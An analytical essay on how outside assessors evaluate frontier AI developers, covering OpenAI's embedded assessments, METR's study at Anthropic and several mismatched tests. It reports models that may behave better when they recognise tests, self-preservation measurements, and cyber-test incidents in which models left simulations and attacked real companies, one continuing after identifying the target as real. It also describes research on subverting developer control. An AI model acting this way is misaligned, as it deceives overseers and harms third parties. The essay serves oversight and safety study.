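OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company gives assessors access to internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". These resources can include model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with researchers. The programme therefore follows the principle of matching access to purpose, and the agreements fit the three purposes quite well.

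Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will mostly check OpenAI's own work by reviewing the scope and quality of its tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaining reward in training without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They will also use a handful of models, including at least one that is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, but Transluce isn't accepting payment.

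Apollo's work is closer to robustness testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

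Together, these claims cover much of what a model's final tests could miss. The third is the hardest to establish because a model that successfully subverted its controls might leave no obvious record. Apollo's answer will depend heavily on the fourth claim and on how much of the internal record it can search.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which the Forum would call supplementation. It could still be useful, but the public shouldn't count it as a second opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

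METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to leaving the question open. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the developer rewards a model for good results on tasks. METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of this second assessment was still under discussion.

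The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Selected alignment tests |
| Contact with staff | Much as between colleagues | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
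| What the developer withholds | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Material it withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed material, unless it grants a request |
| Control over conclusions | No veto | Apollo publishes its own | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

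The limits on staff contact matter because outsiders often learn which records to ask for by talking to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under that rule, an employee who wanted to report a manager's mistake would probably stay silent.

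Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. The rule has some merit, since an engineer may misremember a detail in conversation, and a false attestation would be a serious matter for the company. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an awkward fact that Apollo can't prove from records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

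Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is more damaging because it keeps the public from seeing any results on a model that poses risks before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee can also hear disputes about access. The committee may be able to press the company to act, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so informing it doesn't give outsiders an independent check.

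Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company misjudged a risk, since waiting wouldn't protect anyone from attack.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

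In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Critics say the November agreements don't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar case in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It points to a footnote in which OpenAI itself accepts that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed.

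OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both descriptions can be true, because an assessor can have deep access to a few things without an employee's freedom to move between them. The strongest evidence on the pledge comes from Transluce, which says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, even though it has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessment. Mowshowitz finds that plausible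 but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's earlier and stronger promise. He seems right on both points, at least for this first phase.

The assessments can still be good even though they don't meet the pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks on four fairly precise claims, which is a serious effort. The agreements are much less suited to discovering whether OpenAI has a problem outside those claims.

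### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. It began before the October arrangement, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded programme. The questions were also set in advance. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

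Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. This comes to about 28 person-weeks, far fewer than Apollo will have at OpenAI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

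The estimate depends a lot on which models METR counts. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. But when METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies' models are better tuned to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement.

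METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but regards that figure as very uncertain. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old speed would have been working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, as it had treated an earlier staff survey, because people answered with little effort and individual speed isn't company speed. Suppose staff spend half of the time needed for an improvement on their own work and half waiting for training runs. Making their own work 12 times as fast would speed up the whole process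 by only:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85

The 12-fold estimate could therefore be honest, and even accurate, in a company that was moving less than twice as fast.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

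No test of a model could have revealed this difference. It also affects a safety decision, because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

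### What METR knows and what readers can check

METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

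Readers can therefore see METR's broad method, some of its figures and roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check the most important steps from evidence to conclusion. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR isn't confident in this finding and changed its view of the obstacles several times during the work. If the analysis were public, an outside economist might spot a mistake in the reasoning within an hour.

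Full publication would still have left some questions open. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR's access let it learn what Anthropic knew, but Anthropic also lacked some of the answers.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves weight, because the danger METR was studying would grow if every developer accelerated. But either reason could justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell which one motivated them. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the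 public. A finding of rapid progress might worry regulators and please investors, so it is hard to say how the company's interests would have influenced its redactions.

The terms Anthropic announced in October are better, since they allow redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, but they may have made little difference in this case. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, and a category covering either could include much of what METR relied on. METR's next report from inside the company will show how narrow the categories are. METR has promised to describe its scope, access and limitations openly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

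Letting a second assessor read the unredacted evidence and publish its own conclusion would help more, because readers would still need to trust the assessors but would no longer rely on a single group. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and the evaluator's expertise matter alongside access. Anthropic could also agree to publish redacted passages after a fixed period, because a training method that is secret in November may be common knowledge two years later.

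### General oversight as a fourth purpose

METR's proposals suggest that developers should still match access to purpose when assessors can't know in advance what they will need. In its proposal for assessing alignment, as Mother Jones quotes it, METR wants access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That wording still ties access to a subject, since an employee who studies misalignment needs training code but may never need the sales records. In its approach to risk assessment, set out on 14 October 2026, METR also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

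Employee-level access better suits a fourth purpose, general oversight, which means watching a developer's work for risks nobody has yet identified. Confirmation and robustness testing start from a developer's claim, and supplementation starts from a gap the developer knows about. An overseer starts with neither and has to decide what deserves attention. Once the overseer finds something, such as the drop in alerts, the work becomes one of the other three. General oversight is still a separate purpose because an overseer's main job is choosing where to look, which none of the other three includes.

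The work also calls for a different kind of assessor, an overseer who understands how the whole company operates and stays long enough to notice when something changes. Specialists can come in for a few days when a question requires them. Private contact with staff matters more than in any other kind of assessment, because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document. Since overseers work so closely with the company, they should rotate, as Krell says bank examiners do.

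Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes the work fairly, but METR is in a weaker position than bank examiners. They act under legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement and depends on the company for future access.

Employee-level access wouldn't make the narrower assessments unnecessary. Even if METR's team could read every internal document about a virology test, it would still need a virologist to judge the model's answers, and such access wouldn't help the virologist do that.

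## Assessments whose access or expertise did not fit

A poor fit often becomes clear only after the assessment, when someone asks what the findings were worth. In the three real cases below, the assessors lacked the final model, lacked time, or had more access than they could contain. Two hypothetical cases cover a reviewer with the wrong expertise and one who has access to a model they don't need.

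### GPT-4: too little use of the model

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that later became METR, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested the model for a dangerous ability. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* describes this ability as autonomously gaining resources and evading human oversight. A model with that ability might, for example, earn money online, rent a server and run a copy of itself there.

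The team had early access to several versions of GPT-4, but it couldn't fine-tune any of them and never had access to the version OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, which helped with weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. The team also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect the release.

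The team's skills suited the task better than its access did. The team knew how to build software that lets a model act as an agent, and when the model got stuck, it adjusted the prompts to see whether a small change would help. METR described a simple form of containment from this early work, in which any email the model tried to send went to a researcher, who replied in the recipient's place.

The tests supported only the conclusion that casual users who couldn't fine-tune these versions of GPT-4 were very unlikely to get them anywhere near surviving and spreading on their own. The results couldn't show what the released model would do, or what a better-equipped team could get out of it. Small improvements matter a great deal in tasks with many steps. A model that completes each step of a ten-step task 70% of the time will finish the whole task about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). If fine-tuning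 raises its success on each step to 90%, it will finish about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

METR warned that its evaluations weren't yet robust and gave the lack of fine-tuning as an important reason. When people began to describe METR as an auditor, it replied that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4. It called the work an informal pilot or a research collaboration and said it had not provided meaningful oversight.

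OpenAI itself said that a reliable judgement would need both tests on the final version and fine-tuning by the assessors. Testing the final version was the easier change, since the team already had the tasks and software and could have rerun the most informative tasks in a few days. Neither change guarantees a usable result, as METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol later showed, but without them the tests couldn't answer the question about the model that people were going to use.

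### Claude Sonnet 4.5: too little time

In September 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and UK AISI tested parts of Anthropic's claim that the model was much better behaved than its predecessors. Apollo looked for strategic deception and scheming, and UK AISI looked at how the model acted when it learned that someone planned to replace it.

The two outside groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to do so, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. UK AISI, one of the two, got access on 22 September. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes summaries that the groups wrote "on fairly short notice", and both groups called their findings preliminary. They tested snapshots of the model from before the end of its development. Anthropic calls these snapshots late, but the summaries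 refer to an early one. Anthropic found no significant differences between the snapshots and the final version in the behaviour that the groups studied.

Both groups specialise in testing how models behave, so their expertise fit the task, but the short time probably affected their choice of methods. UK AISI built its tests on an unreleased version of Anthropic's own auditing tool and on an existing Anthropic scenario. That was a sensible way to get results in days, but it made the tests less independent of the developer's methods than tests designed from scratch would have been.

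The findings were mostly favourable. Apollo saw strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models, depending on the task. UK AISI found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1.

In Apollo's evaluations, the model's reasoning referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness of being tested. Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that this awareness explained at least part of the low deception rate.

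A test for deception provides weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose Apollo had seen no deception in 100 runs. The rule of three would put the true rate below about 3%. But if the model recognised 58 of the runs as tests and never deceives when it recognises a test, only the other 42 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. The bound rises further if the model recognised some of those 42 as tests without writing that it had.

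UK AISI's results suggest that models may recognise tests without saying so. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when UK AISI asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the others. The older models may have recognised tests just as well but mentioned it less often.

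Anthropic investigated further with white-box methods, suppressing patterns inside the model that its researchers associated with recognising a scenario as artificial. In some scenarios this made the model behave worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions, but even in the worst case it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of the improvement on certain tests.

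Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the improvement was partly real, but it doesn't show how much of Apollo's 0% was due to awareness of being tested, because Anthropic used its own scenarios. Anthropic also pointed to small trials in ordinary use, which had revealed no surprising change in behaviour. These trials are useful because the model had less reason to suspect a test, but outsiders given a snapshot for a few days can't collect such evidence. At release, then, readers could conclude that the model deceived less than others in Apollo's tests, but not that it would deceive as rarely when it didn't suspect a test.

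More time would have let both groups write more realistic scenarios and repeat them on the final version. The EU Code's 20 business days would have been a reasonable minimum. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports a fuller study that included Sonnet 4.5, the kind of work that takes far longer than a week. The researchers had models act as research assistants at an AI company, looked for sabotage of safety research, and examined whether the models could tell tests from real use.

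More time alone might not have settled the question about Apollo's result, because longer black-box testing can't suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo could have given Anthropic a few of its tasks to rerun with that awareness suppressed, and Apollo could then have scored the answers. This would not have required anyone outside Anthropic to have access to the model's internals.

### Cyber tests that reached real companies

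In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests run by outside assessors. Most of the cases involved Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks and tests how well models can attack them. A separate case involved UK AISI. The attack on Hugging Face is not one of these cases, because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

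The tests measured how far a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, so the assessors used models without some of their normal protections. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only models. OpenAI (2026) also describes settings with reduced safeguards. The models in Irregular's tests had internet access that nobody had intended, whereas UK AISI deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

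Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had reached a real organisation. The earliest incident was in April. In the most serious, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI reported that one of its models had broken into a real site whose name matched a fictional target. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) covers a similar admission by Meta on 5 August.

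Irregular and UK AISI both knew a great deal about hacking, but these tests also required the ability to contain a model that hacks well. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes thousands of simulations before a release, usually with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In 2023, METR's researchers acted as intermediaries between a model and the outside world when handling emails, but nobody can do that for thousands of simulations in so little time.

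#### Who blamed what

The companies agree that the models in Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake, but they describe the mistake differently. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* gives Meta's explanation, citing Reuters.

| Who gives the explanation | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Irregular's tests | A misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access on; the prompt told the model it had none and set no limits on where to look |
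| OpenAI, on Irregular's tests | Irregular's test environment was misconfigured |
| Meta, on Irregular's test | A testing misconfiguration gave the model unintended internet access |
| Irregular | Internet access was available unintentionally, and staff missed that a made-up company name matched a real domain |
| UK AISI, as OpenAI reports | Testers enabled internet access but didn't tell the agents how they could and couldn't use it |

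Irregular adds that it gave the model the addresses of its target inside the simulation, and that the model left the simulation without being told to. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because the prompt seems to have included the target's location but no rule against looking elsewhere.

Two other disagreements are harder to resolve. Irregular says all the disclosures stem from one issue in a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point because it describes each incident and counts the runs. The total is unknown,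 and *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected.

Woodward also finds three explanations in Irregular's account for the clash of names: staff made a mistake, the real domain was too obscure to find, or someone registered it after Irregular had designed the test. Rechecking names before every run would help with newly registered domains, but it wouldn't help much if the original check was careless or couldn't have found the site. Irregular's account has no dates and no measures that outsiders could verify, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

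The developers and Irregular also play down the models' part in the incidents. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, while Irregular thinks the clash of names revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour. The open connection explains how the models got out, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. In all four of its runs, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but never stopped for that reason, whereas a person hired to test a company's security would be expected to stop and ask.

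#### What the tests showed, and what would have prevented the harm

The runs that reached real targets are poor measures of hacking ability because, according to Irregular, the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken into it. The runs are slightly more informative about behaviour. Anthropic notes that its newest model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, which fits a pattern of newer models behaving better. But Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different situation, so the pattern may be due to chance.

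The incidents support much more firmly the conclusion that nobody had reliably checked whether the test environments were closed. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that many people in his field would see this as "sloppy" and that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

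Spot checks of the records would probably have missed the problem. If a reviewer had read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six bad ones would have been only about 4%:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

Automatic alarms on network traffic work much better. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for roughly three months, until the company looked for them after the Hugging Face attack.

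The most useful change for tests that should have no internet access would be a short program that tries to reach an outside address before each run and cancels the run if it connects. The check would take seconds, so even an assessment with a 48-hour turnaround would have time for it. The instructions should also state which systems the model may attack and require it to stop if it finds any other system. Anthropic lists live monitoring and checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

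Sealing every test off from the internet would go too far. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use it, and UK AISI enabled access for the same reason. In these tests, the assessor could limit the connection to an approved list of download sites. UK AISI's instructions named several systems as out of scope but left the use of the open internet unclear, which UK AISI thinks may have contributed to the incident.

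The developer shares responsibility because it decides whether to hand over a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so the developer should provide a less protected version only after the assessor has shown that the environment works as agreed. OpenAI has said it will review how it approves requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, and its requirements for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests.

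### A constructed case: the wrong expertise

In this invented example, a developer claims that its model can't give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The evidence is a test of 200 questions about pathogens, on which the model scores 46%, below the developer's threshold of 60%. Three AI specialists review the test for the developer.

The assessors have excellent access. They receive the questions, answers, scoring rules and transcripts, and have four weeks. They are also good at their own work. They check that the questions weren't in the training data, that the automatic grader agrees with human graders, and that rewording the prompts hardly changes the score. They find no faults and approve the test as a measure of the ability to build a weapon.

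None of them has worked in a laboratory, so they don't notice that 170 of the questions cover general microbiology. Only 30 concern the steps at which a real attempt would be likely to fail. The Frontier Model Forum calls these steps bottlenecks, and suggests that outside reviewers check whether a test's questions represent them. The scores on the two groups of questions tell a different story from the total:

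| | General questions (170) | Bottleneck questions (30) | Total (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under review | 68 correct (40%) | 24 correct (80%) | 92 correct (46%) |
| Another model | 119 correct (70%) | 3 correct (10%) | 122 correct (61%) |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order. The model under review scores below the threshold even though it does well on the steps that matter most, while the other model crosses the threshold mainly by knowing textbook facts. Underrating the first model could lead the developer to release a dangerous model without added safeguards, and overrating the second could lead it to add safeguards that it doesn't need.

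The specialists could validly conclude that the developer ran the test properly and that the score of 46% was reliable, but they had no basis for judging what the score meant. More access wouldn't have helped, because the problem was visible in the questions, which they had already read. A biologist with relevant laboratory experience could probably have found it in a day or two. Because there were only 30 bottleneck questions, the biologist should also have asked the developer to write more before anyone relied on the 80% figure.

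A biologist working alone might have missed a faulty grader, so the team needed both kinds of expertise.

### A constructed case: access nobody needed

In the second invented example, a developer claims that its model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks. It hires a reviewer to judge whether the evidence in a 90-page report supports that claim. The reviewer is good at finding gaps in arguments but has little experience testing or securing models. Because the developer gives every assessor the same package, the reviewer also receives six weeks of access to a helpful-only model.

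The reviewer doesn't need access to the model to answer the question, and having it creates a security risk. An attacker who stole the reviewer's login could ask the model for help with a real attack, and the reviewer may not know how to secure that access. The reviewer could find results the developer left out by reading every transcript behind the report, but not by using the model.

A second, less obvious problem arises when the reviewer tries 30 prompts one afternoon, gets no useful help with an attack, and adds a sentence to the review saying that hands-on testing found nothing of concern. Readers may think the developer's claim has passed an independent test as well as a document review. But 30 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%, even on similar requests. An experienced tester would also have given the model tools and better prompts.

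Access to the model did not affect the quality of the reviewer's judgement of the argument. The sentence about testing adds almost nothing and should be removed. It would be better to give the reviewer the full report, the records behind it and time with the staff, much as OpenAI did for the gpt-oss review. If a reviewer doubts a specific claim about the model's behaviour, the developer can run the relevant prompts while the reviewer watches, or a specialist can test the claim separately.

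### When a narrow finding becomes general assurance

Most of these cases invite the same mistake. An assessor reports that a certain version of a model didn't do something dangerous under certain conditions. Readers then take this to mean that the model is safe. The step from one to the other requires several further assumptions:

1. The assessor tested the version that people will use, or one that behaves like it.
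2. The method would have brought out the danger if it existed.
3. The assessor would have recognised the danger on seeing it.

The tests of GPT-4 couldn't support the first two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluation awareness put the second in doubt, even though the assessors were skilled. The AI specialists in the constructed case failed on the third. People make the same mistake with containment when they assume that a test environment is closed because months have passed without a reported incident, although nobody has set up an alarm that would reveal an open connection.

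When assessors state their scope and access, readers can more easily see which assumptions a finding depends on. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". They add that they didn't have the access Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Readers therefore know that the review can't have uncovered evidence missing from the report.

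According to a separate statement, Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. It is useful to report both the power and how the company used it, because readers then know that Anthropic could have blocked the review and have less reason to suspect that it removed criticism.

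A statement of an assessment's limits needs to be specific. Readers can work out which conclusions to avoid from "we tested an earlier version and couldn't fine-tune it", but not from "our access was limited", which could describe almost any assessment. The assessor should also disclose any part it played in designing the tests. If the developer withholds evidence from the published version, the statement should explain whether the conclusions depend on that evidence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes such withholding in METR's study of research speed.

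A statement of scope works only if people who repeat the finding also repeat its limits. Anthropic printed Apollo's concern about evaluation awareness in its system card, and Fortune (2025) reported that concern right after Anthropic's claim that Sonnet 4.5 was its "most aligned" model. Readers of either could see that the low deception rate might not hold outside the tests. If Anthropic had quoted only the 0% figure, it would have been accurate, but most readers would have misunderstood it. Assessors can reduce this risk by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the finding, where it is harder to leave out: "In less than a week of tests, many of which the model recognised as tests, we saw no strategic deception."
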